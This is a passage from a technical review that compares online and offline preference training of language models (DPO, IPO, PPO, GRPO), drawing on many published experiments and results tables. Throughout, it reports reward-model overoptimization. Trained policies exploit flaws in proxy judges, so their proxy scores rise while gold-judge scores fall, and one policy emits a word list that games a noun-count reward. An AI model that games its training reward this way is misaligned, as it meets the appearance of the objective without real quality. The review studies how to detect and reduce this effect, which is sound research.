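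The online advantage persists in more recent models. In the 2025 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the copy of the policy that wrote the training responses. Offline DPO never refreshes this copy, while online DPO refreshes it at every step. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with GPT-4o as the judge, the starting model scored 27.8, offline DPO 38.2 and online DPO 50.4. Refreshing every five steps gave 49.8, nearly all of online DPO's gain over offline DPO, and refreshing every ten steps gave 43.0.

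Their math experiments are more useful for separating quality from exploitation. There the training judge was a program that checked each final answer against a reference answer. Such a checker can make mistakes when two correct answers look different, but it has no taste for length or style that a policy could learn to flatter. These are the accuracies on two sets of test problems:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath |
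|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the online gain on Math500 and a little under half on NuminaMath. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points on Math500 and about half a point on NuminaMath, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. It is also hard to attribute to a flawed judge, which suggests that an online advantage can persist even when the judge has very few flaws for the policy to exploit.

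The online advantage may appear only with enough judgments, though. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO for a model that predicts protein structures, with a limit on the number of calls to the scoring function. The results are TM-scores, which measure the similarity between two structures and equal 1 for a perfect match. With 100 calls, the methods were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every limit tested. The comparison covers only one protein with five random seeds, and predicting protein structures is very different from chat. Still, the result fits the idea that extra labels help more when they can be applied to the policy's current outputs.

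### Does offline training escape overoptimization?

The falling offline curves in the experiment by Tang and colleagues are evidence against offline training being safer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafael Rafailov, a coauthor of the DPO paper, and colleagues studied this in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

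They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the offline losses DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC replaces DPO's logistic curve with a hinge, max(0, 1 − τh), which is zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead. They tried seven penalty strengths for each loss and model size. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

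Win rates rose and then fell with KL divergence for all three losses. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch (one pass through the data), after at most 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO degraded less than the other losses and showed little or no overoptimization at 6.9 billion parameters. The same rise and fall appeared in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

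The exact position of each peak is uncertain because the group evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, and a win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. The fall could also reflect a mismatch between human and GPT-4 preferences. People labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 scored the policies, so a policy that fitted the human labels more and more closely could score lower with GPT-4 because the two sets of preferences differ.

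That explanation cannot account for the results of a newer replication. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries and used the same gold reward model to label the pairs and to score the policies. With a weak penalty (τ = 0.01), the gold scores of DPO and most of the variants they tried, averaged over three random seeds, peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

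This can happen without a proxy to exploit because the labels don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the SFT model gives A and B equal probability. Two labels compare A with B, and each response wins once. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy keeps A and B equally likely, whether it splits its output evenly between them or almost always writes C. C's quality doesn't affect the loss because no label includes C, so C could be terrible.

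The drift penalty ought to prevent this, but offline it works only near the start. Nguyen and colleagues show why by expanding the loss around h = 0, where training begins. For DPO this gives

−log σ(τh) ≈ log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8

The middle term pushes the policy toward the preferred response, and the squared term restrains it. When the current policy wrote the pairs, the squared term pushes the policy in the same direction as a true KL penalty, but when the SFT model wrote them, this stops holding as the policy moves away from the SFT model. The squared term then restrains the policy only on text the SFT model would have written, and can push probability toward unlabelled responses.

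Their remedy is to weight each stored pair by the probability of the current policy generating both responses, divided by the probability of the SFT model generating them. They cap the weight so that a few pairs don't dominate. The weighted average approximates what online DPO would compute from fresh samples, provided the stored responses cover what the policy now generates. With the weak penalty, weighted DPO didn't decline. But the weights shrink as the policy drifts, which also shrinks the updates, and Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to stopping early. How much of the benefit comes from imitating online training is therefore unclear.

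Early decline isn't inevitable, either. Xiong and colleagues found that their best offline DPO policy could appear after two or three epochs, with τ = 0.1. The stronger penalty is one likely reason, although the models and data also differed. A developer who trains offline can't easily tell which case applies, because there is no proxy score to watch. In the Pythia experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was strongly related to its win rate.

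By the end of training in Ono and colleagues' experiments, the online policy had fallen much further from its best gold win rate than DPO had, so we shouldn't conclude that offline training is more fragile in general. Nguyen and colleagues say that it is, citing Tang and colleagues among others, but their own controlled experiments on overoptimization include no online policy.

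## What happens when the online method is PPO?

The clearest online leads so far come from experiments where both methods used the same loss. PPO differs from offline DPO in its algorithm as well as in the source of its responses, so a gap between them can come from fresh samples, exploitation of the proxy, or how well each algorithm optimizes. When the online method is PPO or GRPO, it beats the offline method in some experiments and loses to it in others.

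### PPO lost to DPO even with the true reward

The results in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO favored the offline method. In the paper's most controlled experiment, Rafailov and colleagues gave a model the opening of an IMDb film review and trained it to continue the review in a positive tone. The SFT model was GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on reviews. An existing sentiment classifier defined the true reward and also labelled the training pairs, always marking the response it scored as more likely to be positive as the preferred one.

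DPO trained directly on these pairs, while ordinary PPO used a reward model fitted to them. Another version of PPO trained on the true reward, which was the classifier's own score. Rafailov and colleagues tried two implementations of this version, one off the shelf and one with normalized rewards and extra tuning. They did 22 training runs across all their methods, mostly varying how strongly they held the policy near the SFT model, and measured true reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned more true reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

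Exploitation can't explain that last result. When the training judge is also the gold judge, inflation is zero by definition. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective also sets a ceiling on how much true reward any policy can earn at a given KL divergence. If DPO scored above PPO there, PPO had not reached the ceiling, although it was training on exactly the right reward. The likely cause is weak optimization. (Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing methods at equal KL has less force here, because the objective itself trades reward against KL divergence.)

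Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO's weakness comes from leaving out the term τ · log Z(x). This term cancels out of the DPO loss and doesn't affect PPO's best policy, but without it PPO's updates can be very noisy. A value model can compensate, but it is hard to train.

PPO also trailed DPO in the paper's other tests. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the best figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model without any preference training, so this baseline is weak evidence of how well PPO can perform.

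### How much tuning changes PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of PPO's poor record came from its settings. They began with a common implementation and a batch of 64 responses, then added three changes in turn. They normalized the advantages to put them on a common scale, enlarged the batch (to 512 responses by default), and replaced the KL penalty's usual fixed reference, the SFT model, with a slow moving average of the policy.

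The dialogue column below gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. The other columns give the share of APPS programming problems that the policy solved with five attempts.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
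| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

For programming, the reward was 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. Basic PPO still halved the SFT model's success rate on introductory problems, even though there was no learned judge to exploit. With the three changes, PPO trained on the same reward performed well above the SFT model. Tuning mattered much less in dialogue, where even basic PPO scored far above offline DPO's 0.611.

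The strength of the KL penalty mattered in dialogue, though. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629 but DPO's only from 0.611 to 0.597, which erased most of PPO's lead. Removing the penalty lowered PPO's score only slightly, to 0.705, so these runs show no sign of severe overoptimization.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used PPO on the same dialogue data to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy, with a 13-billion-parameter gold judge. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Xu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, so the two results may differ partly because of when each group stopped.

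The offline method needs tuning too. Xu and colleagues trained models on a safety dataset and scored them with its official evaluation models, which they had kept out of training. DPO gave safe answers 55% of the time when it started from one model and 72% when it started from another that had already been trained on the dataset's safe responses. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised this to 96%, but the answers were less helpful than when only the pairs with two unsafe responses were removed. PPO stayed above 92% under similar changes. A paper could therefore report a PPO lead on safety of anywhere from a few points to more than 40, depending on how it prepared DPO's data.

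On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO solved 22.4%, and the offline DPO baseline solved none. Many of the DPO model's outputs were meaningless snippets, so PPO's 22-point lead is a poor guide to how it would compare with a working DPO run. PPO's gain over the SFT model is real progress, because tests supplied the reward and hidden tests checked the results. A nearly perfect judge doesn't by itself make offline DPO fail, since Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO policy improved on math problems when a program checked the answers.

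Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. They prove that every policy PPO can reach, by fitting a reward model to the labels and optimizing it exactly, also minimizes the DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach any PPO solution that exploits the reward model, but PPO can't reach every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Their example resembles the three-response case in the previous section, where DPO could favor a response that no label covered, except that here the SFT model never produces that response, so PPO can't produce it either.

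The example depends on a probability of exactly zero. A real language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so a reward model that badly overrates the unlabelled response would lead PPO to the same bad policy. The theorem therefore gives PPO little protection in principle. PPO's practical advantage, if any, comes from applying the KL penalty to its own samples. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO and the reward model both overrated some unlabelled responses, but the penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

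### Six comparisons with the same gold labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared DPO with ordinary PPO while testing a correction to the reward model. They used design A, with the same gold labels for both methods. The SFT model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses, and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, the gold judge, labelled them. These are the shares of comparisons in which the gold judge preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response:

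| Task | Policy | SFT model | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | +19.2 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | +4.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | −17.5 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) | −5.4 |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | +8.9 |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | −1.5 |

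PPO and DPO each lead in three rows of the table, and PPO leads by about 1 point on average. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 points for DPO and 2.7 for PPO, but the others come from single runs. When Ono and colleagues repeated Dr. GRPO three times on similar tasks, the standard deviation of its final win rate ranged from 2.3 to 6.5 points, depending on the model and task. Another random seed could easily reverse the three smallest leads.

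The two largest leads are harder to dismiss. On the same task and with the same type of model, PPO leads at 1 billion parameters and DPO leads at 2.8 billion. PPO's win rate drops from 62.9% to 47.3% between the two sizes, while DPO's rises by 21 points. PPO's drop looks more like a training run that went wrong than an effect of size. Exploitation of the reward model is one possible cause, since PPO with a corrected reward model beat DPO at the larger size, although that version also loosened the KL penalty.

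The tuning favored DPO. Ackermann and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for DPO on the summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter model. For PPO, they used a default penalty strength of 0.05 with both smaller Pythia models, and kept it after a later test showed that 0.03 gave a higher gold score. The GRPO run had a further disadvantage because, to save memory, they trained its 6.9-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of only 1 billion parameters.

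PPO could also improve without a better judge. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model but periodically moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. The gold win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The change resembles the moving reference that helped Xu and colleagues. In half of the table's rows, the gap between DPO and PPO is smaller than this gain.

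The amount of training also differed. In the summarization runs, DPO stopped after 100,000 samples and PPO after 300,000. DPO saw little more than a third of the labelled pairs, while the reward model had access to all of them. This did not put DPO at a disadvantage, because its results got worse when Ackermann and colleagues trained it on the full set. Stopping early avoided some of that decline.

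The table can't show how much of any lead in proxy score was real quality, because Ackermann and colleagues give no matching proxy scores for the two methods.

### When the online policy ends up worse than it started

PPO loses to DPO in the table but is still well ahead of the SFT model. Online training can also make a model worse than the SFT model it started from. When Ono and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO on the AlpacaFarm chat benchmark, the gold win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 37.8% to 26.9%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter one fell from 47.9% to 42.3%. On summaries, the same method raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 35.6% to 89.9%.

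Ackermann and colleagues found that PPO gained 27 points with the smaller Qwen model, whereas Dr. GRPO lost 11 with the same model in the last row of the table above. They used the same gold judge and a shortened version of the same chat data. The two experiments differ in algorithm, response length and other settings, so it's unclear which difference matters most. Presenting either figure alone as the effect of online training on chat would be misleading.

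An appendix to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also compares PPO with DPO. PPO severely overoptimized its reward model and did worse than DPO, which improved on the starting model, Alpaca-7B. According to the paper, DPO did better because it had no reward model to exploit during training, although DPO can overoptimize without one.

The number of labels may partly explain when each outcome occurs. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller labelled sets, using the 1-billion-parameter model and one run per setting. DPO and a weighted variant of it did better when labels were few, but the online methods did better when labels were plentiful. PPO's 19-point lead in the table was measured with plentiful labels.

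A plausible reason is that PPO uses the labels only through the reward model. With few labels, the reward model makes more mistakes, and PPO keeps training on its scores long after it has learned all it can from the labels. A short DPO run has fewer chances to make the policy worse.

Xu and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. When they trained on only one part of the dialogue data, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO still led, but by 0.058 instead of 0.103. The smaller set also covered a narrower range of conversations, so the number of labels may not be the only cause. On this evidence, DPO is still the safer first choice for someone who can collect only a few thousand labels.

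### Separating the samples from the algorithm

Comparing only PPO and offline DPO leaves two changes tangled together. Adding online DPO separates them:

G_PPO − G_DPO = (G_online DPO − G_DPO) + (G_PPO − G_online DPO)

The first bracket compares two policies trained with the same loss, so it measures the effect of sampling new responses. The second compares two online policies trained against the same reward model, so it measures the effect of the algorithm. Both brackets use gold scores.

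Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, ran all three methods on four tasks with rewards that a program can calculate exactly:

- **Unique nouns:** one point for each different noun in a response of 50 tokens.
- **Word collector:** one point for each word used from a list of 30 common ones.
- **Contrastive distillation:** a higher score for text that a larger language model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely.
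- **Math expressions:** a penalty for every character edit needed to turn the policy's step-by-step working into the correct working, so zero is perfect.

Each method began with 50,000 pairs labelled by the true reward. Offline DPO trained on these pairs. For PPO and online DPO, Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to the pairs and kept it fixed during training. The table gives the final true rewards and the two brackets. The units differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

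| Task | DPO | PPO | Online DPO | Effect of sampling | Effect of using PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique nouns | 12.0 | 24.9 | 33.2 | +21.2 | −8.3 |
| Word collector | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Contrastive distillation | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 | +0.14 | −0.42 |
| Math expressions | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 | +13.6 | −9.7 |

Online DPO did best on all four tasks, so sampling online helped on every one. PPO lost part of that gain on two tasks and fell below offline DPO on the other two. If we compared only offline DPO and PPO, online training would therefore seem to help on just half the tasks. The differences on word collector are small and the table has no error bars, so that row is weak evidence.

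The loss attributed to PPO may come from its settings. Singhal and colleagues used a batch size of 64, the same size at which Xu and colleagues' basic PPO did worse than the SFT model on programming problems. Singhal's group reports adjusting the batch size and the KL penalty for stable training, but the last column still comes from one implementation of PPO, so it can't establish a limit of the algorithm.

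In Xu and colleagues' dialogue results, the same split gives the algorithm's effect the opposite sign. Their iterative DPO trains in rounds on the model's own responses, which a reward model labels. It scored 0.678, compared with 0.611 for offline DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Iterative DPO achieved 0.067 of PPO's 0.107 lead over offline DPO, or 63%, and PPO added the other 0.040. Some of that 0.040 may come from PPO's more frequent sampling, because iterative DPO refreshes its responses only between rounds.

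GPT-4's verdicts fit the same order but are less decisive, because either margin could be due to chance. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO to offline DPO 42 times and the reverse 30 times, with 28 ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 times, lost 28 and tied 36.

Sampling didn't help on every measure, either. On the safety dataset, iterative DPO raised the Llama 2 model's safety rate from 95.8% to 99.9% but left it about as helpful as offline DPO did. The PPO model was almost as safe, at 99.5%, and much more helpful. On APPS, iterative DPO scored below the SFT model even though its samples were judged by running tests, while PPO improved on the SFT model at two of the three model sizes. With Xu and colleagues' tuning, PPO could make better use of fresh samples than the DPO loss did.

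In Singhal and colleagues' tasks, the true reward defines what counts as a good response, so a bad response can't be scored as good. But that definition has little to do with good writing. One response to a request for a time-tracking app scored 40 on unique nouns, yet it is a nearly unbroken string of words like "Inventory Gallery Fireworks Quick Launch Office Software". Three of the four tasks also used a policy with only 125 million parameters. These results show which method gets more of a specified reward, but they don't show which one makes a better assistant.

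Singhal and colleagues also measured how often the reward model agreed with the true reward about pairs of the policy's current responses during online DPO. Agreement generally fell as training went on, most clearly on word collector and math, and at some points it was near 50%, the level expected by chance. Online DPO still finished 13.6 points ahead of offline DPO on math. A proxy judge can therefore lose its ability to rank new responses without eliminating the real gains from online training.

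Ono and colleagues saw a similar fall in agreement while their policy's gold score collapsed. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the proxy's mistakes are scattered or consistently favor the same flaw. Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out over many updates and learning stalls, but consistent ones push the policy further toward the flaw with every update. In that case, a low agreement rate is a sign of real damage.

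## How much does online training gain when the judge's errors are corrected?

One way to test how much a judge's errors matter is to correct them partway through training. If the gold score then jumps, the errors were limiting the policy, but they may have mattered even without a jump, because they may have caused damage that a better judge can't undo. Several groups have refitted the reward model during training, some with the old labels and some with new ones. Gold scores usually rose, but only part of the rise came from having a better judge.

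### Why a reward model loses accuracy as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues treat the growing mismatch between the policy's responses and the reward model's training pairs as covariate shift. This is a standard statistical problem in which a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from its training inputs.

More labels don't necessarily help. Suppose quality rises with length up to 100 words and then falls, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. If nearly all the SFT model's responses are shorter than 100 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward no matter how many labels there are. For a policy that writes 150-word responses, the line should slope downward. Enough labels would fix this if the reward model were flexible enough to represent the whole curve, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models can't match human preferences exactly.

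A toy experiment demonstrates the effect with a policy that picks points on a plane and a reward model with only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose at first, then fell as the reward model lost accuracy. Refitting the reward model to suit the current policy after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best possible reward within three rounds.

### Refitting the judge with the old labels

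The refit needs no new labels because the gold judge's verdict on a pair doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Only the frequency of each pair changes as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues therefore give each stored pair an importance weight:

w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x)]

Weighted reward-model loss = −w · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair that the current policy π is twice as likely to write as the SFT model π₀ counts double. Nguyen and colleagues used the same ratio to reweight the DPO loss, whereas here it reweights the judge's training data. Recomputing the weights and refitting the judge after every policy update would cost too much, so Ackermann and colleagues work in rounds:

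1. Compute the weights with the current policy and refit the reward model on the stored pairs.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 new responses. The KL penalty now measures drift from the policy at the start of the round, not from the SFT model.
3. Reset the value model and the optimizer, then start the next round.

All the weights equal 1 in the first round, which is ordinary PPO. These are the gold win rates after three rounds, next to those of PPO or GRPO without the changes:

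| Task | Policy | Uncorrected online | Corrected online | Gain | Corrected lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% | +10.7 | +29.9 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% | +9.1 | +13.5 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% | +28.1 | +10.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% | +14.9 | +9.5 |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% | +3.2 | +12.1 |
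| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% | +3.4 | +1.9 |

The corrected method leads in all six of these rows, including the three where DPO had beaten the uncorrected online policy, two of which are the larger Pythia models. On summaries, the corrected policies trained on no more responses than the PPO policies did, and for Pythia 1B the refits increased the running time by about a fifth. Correction also helped when GPT-4.1 nano served as both labeller and final judge, where the smallest model's win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

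The method changes the KL penalty as well as the judge, so the 9 to 28 point difference on summaries can't be attributed to the judge's errors alone.

### How much of the gain comes from a better judge?

Ackermann and colleagues tested the changes separately in single runs with the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Gold win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value model and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
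| PPO with moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The moving reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, about two thirds, with the original reward model. That leaves at most 4.2 points for the refitted judge, a modest difference for single runs, since the standard deviation across three runs was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method. The split might also change if the refitted judge were added first, but no run combined a refitted judge with a fixed reference.

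Another reason for doubt is that the refitted reward model minimizes almost exactly the same loss as the original one, because its importance weights are nearly equal. Importance weights for long texts are normally extremely uneven because the ratio multiplies over every token. If the policy makes each token 10% less likely than the SFT model did, a pair of 100-token responses gets a weight of about 0.0000000007, and a few other pairs dominate the fit. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues replace w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. That pair now gets a weight of 0.98, and no pair can get more than 1.003.

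If the weighting caused the gain, stronger weighting might increase it. In another set of single runs, Ackermann and colleagues tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, without the cap. The weakest weighting gave a win rate of 74.3% and the strongest 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At the strongest setting, the example pair would get a weight of 0.53, so the weighting did change the reward model's training data. No run refitted the reward model with equal weights, which would have been the natural control. Retraining a network can change its mistakes by chance, and that alone might stop a policy from exploiting the same flaw throughout training.

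A follow-up examined the moving reference on its own. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used Dr. GRPO on the same summarization task, tuned the KL penalty for the Pythia models, and never retrained the judge. The gold win rates were:

| Policy | DPO | Online, fixed reference | Online, moving reference |
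|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, online training matched DPO when the reference was fixed and clearly beat it when the reference moved. Its 76.4% is close to the 75.4% the earlier paper reported with a refitted judge. The two papers use different algorithms, so the similarity may be partly luck, but the result shows that online training could beat DPO on this task without correcting the judge.

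It's less clear why the moving reference helps. In theory it only weakens the penalty. The optimal policy after one round is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/τ). Using that policy as the reference for another round multiplies it by exp(r/τ) again, giving π₀ · exp(2r/τ), which is the optimal policy for a single round at half the penalty. After i rounds the effective penalty is τ/i. But Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the moving reference beat every fixed penalty they tried, and also a penalty that shrank on the schedule τ/i, so the difference must come from the path training takes.

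They also had the gold judge label pairs of the policy's current responses, and measured the fixed reward model's loss on them. Within each round, the loss fell once the proxy score had levelled off. Because the reward model was fixed, the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model judged more accurately. They argue that long rounds lead the policy to flat regions, where small changes to the network barely alter the proxy score, and that sharp peaks in the score are more often errors. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which does not describe text, but their measurements with a language model fit this explanation.

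This complicates the test, because a policy can suffer less from a judge's errors either when the judge improves or when training steers the policy away from them. Some of the moving reference's gain may therefore come from reducing the harm done by the judge's errors, even though nobody corrected the judge. The results for DPO, which has no reward model, fit this reading, since moving the reference changed its win rate by only −1.4 to +1.8 points. Longer training may also explain part of the gain, because the method needs many more updates. The benefit also didn't carry over to chat, where the moving reference changed win rates by +0.5, −0.5 and −3.6 points for three sizes of Qwen model.

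### Buying new labels during training

A more direct correction is to label the policy's current responses, but the labels have to be reliable. Ackermann and colleagues also tested retraining the reward model on fresh responses with guessed labels. Their method samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and assumes that responses in the largest group are better than the rest. On summaries, it scored 5.8 points below PPO with Pythia 1B and 7.7 points below with Qwen.

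Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, runs online DPO with a reward model as the judge, but at regular intervals it sends a few of the policy's current pairs to the gold judge for labeling. In most settings, it picks the pairs whose two responses have the closest reward model scores. The new labels update the reward model and also train the policy directly. On the word collector task, D2PO used two gold labels for every 32 pairs that the policy trained on.

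The comparison with a static reward model used equal numbers of gold labels. For word collector, the static model learned from 5,600 labelled pairs, all collected before training. D2PO started with 1,600 and collected the other 4,000 during training. Over three runs, the static model led to much lower average gold rewards than the methods that collected labels during training. The same was true on the other three tasks with exact rewards.

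The paper reports most of these results only as curves, but it gives two scores for word collector. Online DPO with a static reward model scored 7.8, even when that model had 50,000 labels. Online DPO with only gold labels and no reward model scored 16.2 with a budget of 4,000 labels on current responses. Compared with this gold-only version, D2PO scored higher on word collector and contrastive distillation and reached its maximum sooner on unique nouns, but had no clear advantage on math.

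The accuracy measurements fit these results. The static reward model's accuracy fell toward chance, while D2PO's updated reward model avoided this decline and sometimes became more accurate. In a more realistic test, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and a large public reward model as the gold judge, D2PO again earned more gold reward than online DPO with a static judge, but its reward model had a smaller advantage in accuracy.

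These gains can't all be attributed to correcting the static judge's errors, because fresh labels also add new information. If the starting model rarely used more than five of the listed words, the original pairs would give almost no evidence about whether a response with fifteen is better than one with twelve. Labeling such a pair corrects the reward model, but it would also help a policy trained without one. The gold-only version of online DPO doesn't separate these effects, because it both removes the proxy's errors and adds the same kind of information. A fairer test would also train offline DPO on the pairs that D2PO collected. Without that comparison, D2PO's lead over offline DPO shows the value of choosing when to collect labels, rather than the value of online training from a given set of labels.

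### Retraining between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closer to isolating the judge's effect. They ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model as the judge, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. In each round, the latest policy generated responses to 1,000 prompts, the gold judge labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. In the most robust version, the policy then restarted from the SFT model with the same PPO settings, so only the reward model differed between rounds.

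In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. The scores improved even when each reward model was trained only on its own round's labels, so the improvement didn't depend on a larger training set. Pooling the labels from every round worked better. Most of the gain came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The KL penalty was very weak, at 0.0001, which probably made the first judge's errors more harmful than in ordinary training.

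Correcting the judge helped less when each round continued training the previous round's policy. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to recover, and in one version the average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A small gain after a late correction is therefore weak evidence that the judge's errors were harmless.

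In a larger experiment, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with labels from a gold judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its baseline, which it calls offline RLHF, is actually online training against a fixed reward model, fitted once to the SFT model's responses. The alternative updated the reward model after every batch of 64 new labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the best version of this alternative matched what the baseline achieved with 200,000.

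Part of that tenfold saving comes from choosing better pairs to label. For each prompt, the best version sampled 16 responses and sent the gold judge the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. Online updates without this selection also beat the fixed judge, but by less. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million labels, is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

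Asghari and colleagues found that even with frequent updates to the judge, the policy's win rate collapsed after enough batches unless they lowered the learning rate, stopped early or changed the policy's update rule. The usual rule adjusts a response's probability in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of its chance of beating the alternative. They replaced this with p − ½ + ε, where ε is a small positive number that gives every sampled response a slight upward push. This prevented the collapse and gave better results than the other two remedies. Since the change affects only how the policy uses the scores, an out-of-date judge probably wasn't the only cause of the collapse.

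## Where can a real online advantage come from if both methods start with the same labels?

When online and offline training start from the same gold labels, the online policy gets no extra human judgment. The proxy judge learns from the very pairs that DPO or IPO trains on directly, and the proxy alone labels the policy's fresh responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state the puzzle in terms of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a dataset can't add information to it. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information in the labels, and sampling from the policy can't restore it. (The puzzle doesn't arise when a gold judge labels the fresh responses, as in Xiong and colleagues' online rounds, because those labels are new.)

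A shortage of labels alone doesn't explain the online advantage. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training lead to the same policy, however few labels there are, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the ideal policy.

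The proof, like Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' theorem, assumes ideal optimization. A real training run uses only part of the information in its data, and the competing explanations differ in which information they claim offline training leaves unused.

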